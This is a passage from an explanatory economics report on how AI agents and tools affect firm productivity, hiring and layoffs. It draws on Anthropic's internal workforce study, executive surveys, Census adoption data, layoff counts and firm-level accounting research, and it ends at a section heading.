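This doesn't mean that each employee has the equivalent of six extra colleagues. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that when an agent splits a job among helpers, the count adds up all their hours, so ten helpers working side by side for an hour make ten hours. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that shorter waits count as work. The ratio is also based on a 40-hour week for employees. That is probably too low for a fast-growing start-up, and if so, the ratio is too high.

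Output per person rose too. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. Data scientists ran far more queries, and lawyers, sales representatives and staff who handle suppliers' invoices also completed more work. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the researchers' own warning that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact".

Much else changed at Anthropic over these months, so the researchers also compared 192 engineers who had started using coding agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison used difference-in-differences, so company growth that affected everyone in the same month should cancel out. Engineers wrote significantly more code after adopting agents.

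Engineers may have adopted coding agents just as they started a large coding project, which would exaggerate the effect. Such timing probably can't explain most of a fivefold rise, since it accounted for at most 23% among the GitHub developers. The comparison group is a bigger worry, because engineers who don't use coding agents at a company that sells them probably do unusual work.

The quality check has a similar weakness. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the project. People deleted or reversed about the same share of each within 90 days. But engineers choose which work to delegate. In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers said in a survey that they preferred to delegate work that was easy to check or mattered little, and kept most design decisions for themselves (Anthropic,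 2025). If they still do, the agents write the easier code, and a similar deletion rate makes the agents look better than they are.

Sales should be more informative for other firms, because a closed deal is much closer to revenue than a commit is. Representatives closed more deals after they adopted agents. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, cites one account executive who estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of routine work, and another employee who had time for 30% more customer meetings. But Anthropic's revenue was soaring, and representatives close more deals when demand is rising, with or without agents.

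Anthropic's revenue per employee is two to four times what Google's and Meta's were in their fifth year. This comparison is weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity, because an AI company needs vast computing power to generate its sales and revenue per employee ignores that cost. As at Klarna, the ratio also leaves out outsourced work, which at Anthropic includes handling some support requests.

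### Agents that wait for people

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer a question, approve a result or give the next instruction. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also reports how long staff in each department would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. A week of output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks. Staff don't need to read all of it, but someone has to decide which parts matter.

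The agents are not much help in judging which problems are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a badly cut finger.

Hochstein, a software engineer, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because a firm pays employees by the hour even when they are idle but pays for AI by the token, so a waiting agent costs almost nothing. The 80% would show a bottleneck only if faster answers from people led to more useful work, and Anthropic hasn't measured that.

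Changes in how employees work are better evidence that attention is scarce. Employees increasingly do what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which means organising agents rather than doing the task itself. They write standing instructions, build dashboards to monitor the agents and set one agent to review another's work. One agent sorts the requests that other agents send to people. Meta-work grew from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and was highest in the infrastructure team, at 29%. The 22% is a share of sessions, although Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time. An automatic classifier estimated it from 2,000 one-line summaries.

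The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The company's growth explains part of the increase, because there are more people to consult. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody, perhaps because agents have taken over the work they did alone and left them with the decisions that need discussion.

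### Fewer junior engineers

Junior employees made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share hardly changed outside the technical departments.

These are shares of a workforce that tripled within a year. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total, as Anthropic hired even faster in sales, finance and recruiting. If all these changes happened over the same period, Anthropic now has about 180 junior technical employees for every 100 it had at the start. The same growth would have required about 275 if juniors had remained 21% of technical staff.

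There is some evidence that AI is the cause. In an April 2026 Anthropic survey, about a third of its machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said AI had led them to recruit fewer people. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in jobs where staff used Claude for more complex work. Anthropic's rising fame may also have contributed, since a company that experienced engineers want to join has less need to train beginners.

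Interviewers now look for different qualities. Wilmers and colleagues used software to analyse the scorecards of thousands of people hired since 2024. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs and from 7% to 28% for other jobs. In technical interviews, interviewers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on specialist knowledge. Junior engineers usually work on well-defined tasks, which agents do well, and few can yet show the judgement managers now want.

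Anthropic offers its staff shares, tracks which jobs are at risk and moves people into new roles. But according to the study, these protections for existing staff "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".

### Why AI saves most on adjacent steps

Each time work passes from an agent to a person, the person has to stop and check it. Exposure scores leave out this cost. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model around it. (Demirer also worked on the GitHub study.)

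In the model, a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also pass its result to another AI step without a person checking it. Demirer and colleagues call an unbroken run of AI steps a chain. The person checks only the final result, so a chain of three steps needs one check, the same as a single step. But a longer chain has more places to go wrong.

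Suppose an analyst's job has six steps that take 30 minutes each by hand, and AI can do three of them. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes 25 minutes per attempt, whether the attempt covers one step or three. The AI gets each step right 90% of the time. When it gets one wrong, the analyst notices and has the AI redo every step in that attempt.

If the three steps are scattered among the analyst's own, each needs a separate check. A step then takes 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 minutes on average, and all three take 83 minutes instead of 90. If they are adjacent, one check covers all three. The AI gets all three right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the chain takes 25 / 0.729 = 34 minutes. Exposure is 50% in both cases, but the saving is 7 minutes (4% of the whole job) when the steps are scattered and 56 minutes (31%) when they are adjacent.

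The table shows the fastest way to do the three steps at different levels of reliability.

| AI's success rate per step | Three adjacent steps | Three scattered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 90 minutes, all by hand | 90 minutes, all by hand |
| 66% | 87 minutes, all by AI | 90 minutes, all by hand |
| 80% | 49 minutes, all by AI | 90 minutes, all by hand |
| 90% | 34 minutes, all by AI | 83 minutes, all by AI |
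| 99% | 26 minutes, all by AI | 76 minutes, all by AI |

When the AI's success rate rises from 64% to 66%, the analyst with adjacent steps goes from doing all three by hand to doing none of them. This changes half the job but saves only 3 minutes at first. Most of the saving comes later, as the AI gets better and the analyst has to repeat fewer attempts. With scattered steps, the analyst has no reason to use AI until it succeeds more than 83% of the time.

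In the 80% row, a single step takes 31 minutes with AI and 30 by hand, so a manager who judged each step separately would leave all three with the analyst. Giving all three to AI together saves 41 minutes, because it removes the checks in between. Demirer and colleagues stress that firms may give AI a step that people do better in order to keep an unbroken chain of AI steps.

This depends heavily on the assumption that checking a chain is no harder than checking one step, but a mistake in the first step can be hard to spot in the finished report. At 90% reliability, adjacency stops helping once checking the chain takes about 61 minutes instead of the assumed 25. The model fits work whose result is easy to test, such as a program that either runs or doesn't, better than it fits legal advice.

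Demirer and colleagues tested the idea on O\*NET's occupations, using exposure ratings and records of what people use Claude for. They had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order, and found that tasks done with AI tended to be consecutive. Among occupations with equal exposure, workers used AI for fewer of the exposed tasks when those tasks were more scattered. Similar tasks in different occupations were also more likely to be done with AI where the neighbouring tasks were.

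These results support the model, but the evidence would be stronger if the order of the tasks came from watching people work instead of from a language model's guess. Neighbouring tasks may also share files and software, which could make AI use cluster even if clustering saved no checks.

Anthropic's engineers seem to be letting AI do longer chains of steps without a person. In early 2025, Claude Code took about 10 actions in a row before it needed human input, and six months later it took about 20, according to Anthropic. Having agents review each other serves the same purpose, since it replaces a human check in the middle of the work.

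### Combined roles and flatter firms

Over a longer period, a firm can also change who does what. Specialists are good at their own steps, but each time one passes work to another, they lose time explaining and waiting. Demirer and colleagues argue that if AI takes over several specialists' steps, it can make sense to combine those steps into one job and have one person check the result.

Some roles at Anthropic have begun to merge in this way. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that non-technical employees used AI for coding about twice a month each in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. One salesperson spent three or four hours building a dashboard that would previously have taken engineers several days. Most of the benefit may be that the salesperson no longer has to wait for an engineer. In the 2025 survey, engineers also described working outside their specialism,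 such as database engineers designing screens.

Anthropic now has 17 engineers for each product manager, the person who decides what a team should build. Hochstein was surprised that the ratio is rising, because faster coding should increase the need for people with product ideas. Engineers may be making more product decisions themselves, or Anthropic may simply have hired engineers faster.

It is less clear whether AI makes firms flatter, with fewer layers of management and more people reporting to each manager. Some Anthropic staff said in 2025 that colleagues now asked Claude first and brought them fewer questions, which should let a manager look after more people. The extra meetings suggest the opposite. Uber has cut middle management, but its chief executive did not attribute the cuts to AI. None of this evidence measures how many people report to each manager, so a firm shouldn't count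 on being able to cut a layer of management.

The model also does not determine what skills the combined jobs will need. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the person who checks a chain could be less skilled than the specialists it replaces. Anthropic is hiring more experienced people instead, probably because spotting a subtle mistake in an agent's work takes experience.

### Why other firms reorganise later

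Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, much like Anthropic. They said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. These answers may be biased, because all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers and people who have just reorganised a department have reason to believe it was worthwhile. But the answers fit the model, in which a firm that keeps its old jobs misses the savings from longer chains.

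Established firms still have good reasons to wait. In the analyst example, suppose retraining and new procedures add the equivalent of 20 minutes to each job. A new firm with nothing to change would switch at 66% reliability. The established firm would wait until 71%, and its working time on the three steps would then drop at once from 90 minutes to 70. Its records up to that point would show no gain from AI, so a forecast based on them would miss the drop.

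The Copilot trial's unchanged meetings suggest that redesign also needs people's agreement, and some of those people stand to lose their jobs or their teams. Anthropic avoided much of this problem by growing. A company that triples in a year has at least two-thirds of its staff in their first year, and they have few old routines to defend. It can also find new work for people whose tasks disappear. When AI took over writing the greetings on Claude's website, the team responsible moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. In 2026, employees with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change department in a given month than in 2025. An insurer with flat sales has few such openings, so the same redesign would more often lead to redundancies.

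Anthropic's usage would also be expensive for other firms to copy, because Anthropic runs its own models at cost while its customers pay the price it charges. Six hours of agent work for every employee hour might pay for itself when the employees are engineers earning $300,000, but a firm whose clerks earn $60,000 would need far cheaper agents.

Record-keeping is another obstacle, because agents can only use what they can read. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic discourages private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages. Many firms make important decisions by phone or in the corridor, and they would have to write those decisions down before an agent could handle several steps in a row.

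## What executives report and what they forecast

Klarna, Uber and Anthropic are unusual companies, and each chose which figures to publish. Surveys of executives cover thousands of more typical firms, many of which have hardly used AI. The surveys also record executives' forecasts, which researchers can later compare with what happened.

### Little effect so far, more expected

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, including chief executives and finance chiefs, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American and British respondents were unpaid and took part after a phone call to confirm their identities. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

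Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, most often to write text. Yet about nine in ten executives said it had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity, defined in the survey as sales per employee. On average, executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% and had almost no effect on employment.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected larger changes than the average, with a 2.3% rise in productivity and a 1.2% fall in employment. If firms passed the whole 1.4% on to customers as lower prices, sales growth of 0.8% would imply a price elasticity of about 0.6. In Bessen's model, employment falls at that elasticity, as the executives expected. The comparison is loose because nobody asked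 the executives how AI would affect prices.

The British executives who expected job losses and said how they would happen expected about two-thirds of them to come from hiring fewer people, the same method that Klarna and Uber described.

Employees were more optimistic about jobs than executives were. Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions, and they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%. The study's summary compares that 0.5% with the executives' −0.7%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points, but the executives' figure covers four countries. The gap with American executives alone is 1.7 points. Executives are probably the better guide to headcount because they set the hiring budget.

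### An average made mostly of zeros

A firm can't use the 1.4% average as its own forecast. Executives could choose only no effect, a small effect of up to 5% in either direction, or a large effect of more than 5%. For productivity, 60% expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The gains contribute (0.25 × 2.5) + (0.12 × 7.5), or about 1.5%, and the few firms that expected a loss lower the average to 1.4%.

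The overall average is too high for the 60% who expected no effect and much too low for the 37% who expected a gain, whose own average is about 4%. The overall average also depends on the value assigned to the top answer, which has no upper limit. If the executives who chose that answer expected 15%, the overall average would be about 2.3%.

Executives may also answer "no effect" when the effect is too small to notice. An executive whose sales rose 5% last year cannot tell whether AI contributed half a percentage point of that growth. Nine in ten executives noticed no effect, but this doesn't show that nine in ten firms had none.

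Even the nine-in-ten figure depends on how the answers are combined. In the February version of the study, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80% of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity, while in the March revision they wrote nine in ten. Both can be right, because if 90% of firms report no effect on employment and 89% report none on productivity, the share reporting no effect on either could be anywhere from 79% to 89%.

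### Reported gains and the gains that revenue implies

Financial executives reported much larger gains in another American survey from the same months. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 of them, who said on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. The American executives in the four-country survey had reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years in total.

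The difference between the two surveys is more likely to come from their wording than from careless methods at one of them, because the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta took part in both. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, while Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker. A finance chief can believe that staff produce more analysis without thinking that the firm sells more.

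Baslandze and colleagues could test this, because they also asked how AI had affected revenue and employment. From those two answers they calculated a second measure:

*implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment*

If AI raises a firm's revenue by 1% and cuts its employment by 0.5%, the implied gain is 1.5%.

| Average effect of AI on labour productivity | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
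|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Gap | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, because staff first spend time experimenting and learning, and customers pay for better products only later. In all four broad sectors they compared, the gain executives reported for 2025 was close to the gain implied for 2026, as if revenue lagged by a year.

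The 2026 figure, however, is a forecast by the same finance chiefs, so it is evidence only that they expect revenue to catch up. They also expect the gap to be just as wide in 2026. That could happen if new gains keep arriving before the revenue from them, but it could equally happen if part of the reported gain never becomes revenue. The office-assistant trials make the second explanation plausible, since staff saved time that their employers mostly failed to turn into measurable output.

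The answer categories may add to the gap. Baslandze and colleagues counted "little to no change" as zero and an increase of 1–5% as 3%. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.8% and cuts its employment by 0.6%. Productivity rises by 1.4%, which counts as 3% if the finance chief reports it directly. The revenue and employment changes are each below 1%, so both count as zero and the implied gain is zero. The result is a gap of 3 points, even though no gain has been delayed. Baslandze and colleagues still found a gap when they used the top or bottom of each range instead of the middle, but answers of "little to no change" still counted as zero.

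Where AI raised revenue per worker, it seems to have done so more by increasing sales than by cutting costs. The implied gain was larger at firms that had invested in AI to improve their products or reach customers. Wanting to cut labour costs was not clearly linked to the gain, except at larger firms. A gain that comes from sales is harder to forecast from time savings, and some of the new customers may have come from competitors.

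### Half of the planned spending comes from one company

Average spending is even less representative. *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, while the mean was $8.3 million. Nine in ten firms planned to spend $750,000 or less.

The mean planned spending of $8.3 million largely reflects one company. With 700 answers and a standard deviation of $154 million, the published figures imply that the biggest spender planned to spend at least $2.8 billion, roughly half of the total for the sample.

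Median planned spending on AI was $258 per employee at firms with at least 500 staff and $357 at smaller firms, roughly the price of a $25 monthly licence for each person over a year. Uber, by contrast, allowed its employees $18,000 a year for a single coding tool. Firms spending only a few hundred dollars per employee could hardly expect AI to transform their output, and half of the finance chiefs reported no productivity gain in 2025.

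### Why surveys put AI use anywhere from 18% to 78%

The US Census Bureau surveys a far larger group of businesses about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function such as marketing or IT. Yotzov and colleagues put AI use at 78% of American firms in the same months.

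| Survey of US firms | What counts as use | How firms are weighted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any technology on a list, including robotics | By employees | 78% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Spending on AI in the past year | Equally | 59% |
| Bonney and colleagues | Workers use AI in their tasks | By employees | 41% |
| Bonney and colleagues | Workers use AI in their tasks | Equally | 23% |
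| Bonney and colleagues | AI in a business function | By employees | 32% |
| Bonney and colleagues | AI in a business function | Equally | 18% |

Weighting by employment matters because large firms use AI more and there are few of them. For example, if 9 of 90 firms with 10 employees each use AI, and 6 of 10 firms with 1,000 employees each do, then 15% of the firms use AI but they employ 56% of the workers. A supplier counting possible customers needs the share of firms, while someone studying jobs needs the share of workers.

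Weighting can't explain all of the difference, since the Census figure weighted by employees is still only 32%. A list of technologies reminds executives of uses they might otherwise forget. Who chose to respond may also matter, because only about a tenth of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted did, and keen users of AI may be more or less likely than others to respond.

The Census Bureau has also changed its question, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use "in any business function". A manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Part of the rise from 5% of firms in February 2024 to 18% in December 2025 may therefore come from the new wording.

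Among the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% of firms said it had reduced employment. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports a similar pattern in its region, where firms mostly used AI to expand output with the staff they had.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more business functions or invested more in it operationally. After accounting for both, they found that workers' use of AI in their own tasks was not significantly linked to job cuts. This fits the evidence from office assistants, where the minutes saved were scattered and rarely added up to a whole job. But these are only correlations, and a firm that had already decided to shrink might put AI into more departments to cope.

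The 2% could therefore rise without any improvement in AI if firms use it for more of their work. In the survey, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three functions or fewer.

### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

The figures from layoff announcements are more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's figures. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts.

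A sixteenfold rise in a month more likely reflects a few large announcements than a change in what AI can do, which doesn't change that fast. The announcements are plans, sometimes for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its supply-chain staff by 20–30% through automation by 2030.

Employers choose which reason to give for job cuts, and investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about weak sales. Cuts attributed to AI were 160% higher than in the same months of 2025, while total cuts were down 41%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These figures imply that AI-attributed cuts rose from about 55,000 to 142,000, while cuts for all other reasons fell from about 1.1 million to 540,000. Some of the increase may be relabelling, if firms that would have cited restructuring in 2025 now cite AI, but the totals aren't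 enough to determine how much.

Baslandze and colleagues calculated that finance chiefs' expectations implied about 500,000 fewer American jobs in 2026 because of AI, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with the cuts concentrated at large firms. If a third of that reduction came from existing staff leaving, as the British executives expected, it would be about 167,000 people. The announced cuts are of similar size, but the match is partly luck, because the one-third share comes from a different country and a longer period. If that share is roughly right, a count of layoffs misses most of AI's effect on employment.

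Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast recommend that a layoff plan name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is also a good test for outsiders to apply to a layoff announcement, which would fail if it mentioned only "efficiency".

Investors don't seem convinced that AI layoffs raise profits. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of announcements by US public companies about AI investments and layoffs. On average, share prices barely changed when companies announced AI layoffs. Shareholders may have already expected the savings, or taken the layoffs as a sign of weak demand.

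Ma offers another explanation, which is that layoffs turn the remaining staff against AI and so cancel the gain. He found that firms were more productive when their employees wrote more favourably about AI on the employer-review site Glassdoor. But low productivity could also cause the negative views, because people at a struggling company have more reason to fear new technology.

### Promises on earnings calls

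Executives of listed companies also discuss AI on quarterly earnings calls with investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify sentences in about 490,000 transcripts. In the last quarter of 2025, 15.6% of sentences about productivity concerned AI, up from 1.5% three years earlier, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

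About 95% of the AI sentences described future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences. Only about 0.8% of what executives said about productivity at the end of 2025 described gains they had already made from AI.

The 95% has barely changed since 2023, according to *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the gains that executives promised in 2023 had arrived by 2025, a larger share of their talk about AI should have described gains already made. But far more firms now discuss AI, and their new promises may have hidden such a shift. Aakash Kalyani, one of the researchers, takes the optimism seriously because firms that speak well of AI have also raised their investment. That spending suggests they believe what they say, but it doesn't show whether the gains will come.

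National productivity figures can neither confirm nor refute these claims. US productivity growth has picked up since 2023, and the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* calls AI a plausible contributor but unlikely to be the only one. Labour productivity grew by 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. The gain that American executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues works out at about 0.1% a year, far too small to detect when growth changed by 0.7 points between those two years.

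Serdar Ozkan, another of the researchers, suggests that some gains are real but disappear when prices fall. If a firm's staff produce more but its prices fall, its finance chief could correctly report both higher output per worker and no effect on revenue. Falling prices could therefore explain some of the gap that Baslandze and colleagues attribute to delay.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

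Both teams of survey researchers checked their executives' ordinary forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues compared forecasts of sales growth with what the same firms reported a year later, and called the forecasts accurate. But in one of their national panels, firms that forecast 10 percentage points more sales growth than others achieved only 4.9 points more. The equivalent figure for employment growth was 4.7 points. Executives in that panel knew something about their own firms' prospects, but the actual differences between firms were about half as large as they predicted.

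Baslandze and colleagues found that forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs for 2022 to 2025 were close to the outcomes. They compared sector averages, in which one firm's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, so the result is much better evidence for the accuracy of average forecasts than of a single firm's. The forecasts also looked only one year ahead and covered familiar quantities. An executive forecasting AI's effect over three years must also predict how the technology will develop.

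The few forecasts about AI that can be checked look too high. In the winter of 2025–26, firms told the Census Bureau that AI use would rise from 18% to 22% within six months. By 3 May 2026 it had reached 19.8%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The six months were not yet over, but Bonney and colleagues report that in April firms still expected AI use to reach about 22%, though by the autumn, later than they had first forecast.

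Healthcare Economist's *Impact of AI on the economy* quotes a 2024 study by the Census team, in which about 5% of firms using AI said it had changed their employment. The share was expected to rise to 12% in the near future. The 2% in the latest survey isn't directly comparable because it counts only decreases. But for the 12% forecast to have been right, about five times as many firms would need to have added jobs because of AI as cut them. Executives in the four-country survey reported increases and decreases in roughly equal numbers, so the forecast was probably too high.

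Forecasts that overstate AI's effect now could still prove too low later, because AI is improving quickly and executives keep revising their views. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a 1.4% cut. That 0.6-point increase was about four times the 0.14% fall in employment they had seen from AI so far.

Finance chiefs' reported results for 2026 will provide a better test of whether delay explains the gap that Baslandze and colleagues found. If it does, the gain implied by revenue and employment should be near 1.8%. A figure still close to 0.6% would suggest that much of what executives call productivity is never reflected in their firms' sales.

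## What company accounts and spending records show

Executives can misjudge how AI has affected their firms, but company accounts record actual sales, wages and staff numbers. Economists have linked these accounts to surveys, earnings calls and payment records that show which firms use AI. Their estimates range from clear gains to clear losses. One difficulty is that firms that adopt AI already differed from the rest, so in a simple comparison, their earlier advantages look like effects of AI.

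### A 4% gain at European firms

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to get around this problem with data on American firms. The European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending arm, surveys about 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and 800 in the US each year about their investment and whether they use big data analytics and AI. The researchers combined the answers with the firms' accounts.

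The study matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size, with similar investment, innovation, management and financing. It then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the European firm would. Economists call this share an instrumental variable because it predicts adoption but doesn't depend on whether the European firm has a good manager or a good year.

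Suppose European firms whose American counterparts use a lot of AI are 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it than other European firms, and their labour productivity is 0.4% higher. If AI is the only reason for the difference, adopting it raises productivity by 0.4 / 0.10 = 4%. But if 0.2 percentage points of the gap arise because those firms are in lines of business that are doing well for other reasons, the true effect is 2%. Aldasoro and colleagues allow for differences between sectors, countries and years, which removes the most obvious of these other reasons but perhaps not all of them.

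Their actual estimate is also 4%, a one-off rise in the level of labour productivity, not extra growth every year. Employment did not fall, and workers at the adopting firms earned higher wages. The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker has more equipment and software.

If the 4% rise in output per worker came from additional capital alone, the owners may have gained very little. In a standard model where capital receives a third of what a firm produces, that rise takes about 12.5% more capital per worker, which costs about 4.2% of output, slightly more than the gain. Some of the 4% could instead have come from higher total factor productivity, which is also compatible with steady employment and would leave more for owners and staff.

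Medium and large firms gained the most. They also adopt AI more often. Among firms with more than 250 employees, 45% used it, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. A likely reason is that some costs of adopting AI hardly depend on a firm's size. If AI raises a firm's output by 4% and cleaning up its data costs €200,000, that cost equals a full year's gain for a firm that produces €5 million a year, but only a tenth of a year's gain for one that produces €50 million.

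Firms that spent more on training, software and data also gained more from AI. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that an extra percentage point of spending on training amplified AI's effect by 5.9%, and an extra point on software and data by 2.4%. Taken literally, the extra training raises the gain from 4% to only 4.24%, but if the figure means 5.9 percentage points, the gain rises to 9.9%. A manager setting a training budget would need to know which reading is right, and whether training caused the larger gain or firms trained more people where they already expected AI to work well.

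The researchers themselves warn that their result may be a snapshot that doesn't last, according to heise online's *Economically significant*.

### Gains that faded in Ireland

*Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and found that the productivity gains from adopting AI were, on average, small, took time to appear and soon disappeared. The study matched adopters with non-adopters that had seemed about as likely to adopt AI, then used a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the effect separately for each period after adoption. A single average like the European 4% can't show how gains change over time.

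The gain may have faded because rivals adopted the same tools and prices fell, passing the benefit to customers, or because the tools stopped helping. The two would look much the same in accounts that measure output by revenue.

Irish firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security had larger gains than firms that used it for other purposes, and these gains came at once and lasted. The same was true of firms that adopted robotic process automation, software that carries out routine steps such as copying data from one program to another. When researchers test many uses separately, a few will look good by chance, but a second study found a similar pattern. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for the business association Eurochambres, used European data for 2021 to 2025 and found that the link between AI and labour productivity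 was strongest for image recognition and process automation. The link was also positive for marketing and sales.

Colajanni's result is a correlation, and it may be that more productive firms automate more. Still, it makes sense that gains from process automation and marketing would show up in accounts. Automating a process often removes a whole task, so the firm can use the saved time, and better marketing brings in revenue directly.

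### Why productivity may fall before it rises

A firm needs clean data, training and redesigned work before it can profit from AI. These complementary investments should bring returns for years, as a machine does, but accountants mostly treat them as ordinary running costs. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical firm has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 a year. For two years, five of them stop serving customers to prepare the firm for AI. They then return to their usual work, and AI raises everyone's output by 8%.

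| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff serving customers | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Recorded output per year | $10.0m | $9.5m | $10.8m |
| Investment missing from the accounts, per year | none | $0.5m | none |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $95,000 | $108,000 |

In the first two years, measured productivity is 5% lower because the accounts leave out what the five people are building. Starting in the third year, the firm earns back its $1 million investment in 15 months. If the project fails, the firm loses the $1 million, but its accounts for the first two years look the same as if the project had succeeded. A manager who sees productivity fall after adopting AI can't tell from the accounts whether a gain will follow.

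Many firms may not have started on the investment. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, which describes research for a British technology company, reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere in their work, but only a quarter have reorganised their work around it. It also reports that 6% of firms get at least 5% of their profits from AI.

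The best evidence for a J-curve comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, collected with the US Census Bureau. Productivity fell significantly after factories began using AI and rose in the medium term. Half-finished goods piled up, which suggests that the early loss came from disrupted production and was more than an accounting effect. The factories also bought more robots and cut staff. The paper's Census Bureau version reports that profitability fell too.

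McElheran and colleagues found that early adopters grew faster on average, but only "conditional on weathering the initial 'dip'". Suppose ten factories adopt AI and all lose 10% of their output at first. Six recover and end up 10% above where they began, while the other four stay 10% below. The average gain is 10% among those that recovered but only 2% among all ten. A firm deciding whether to adopt AI needs the 2% figure, because it doesn't yet know whether it will recover. Established firms may be more likely to struggle. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI requires "systemic change", which causes friction for them in particular.

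These factories used AI built for industrial production and adopted it before ChatGPT existed. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021, and that the figure was far lower after weighting by how intensively they used it. An office that subscribes to a chatbot needs no robots and has no half-finished goods, so its early loss should be smaller. But it could face a similar disruption if it redesigns its work around AI agents.

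### Listed firms before and after ChatGPT

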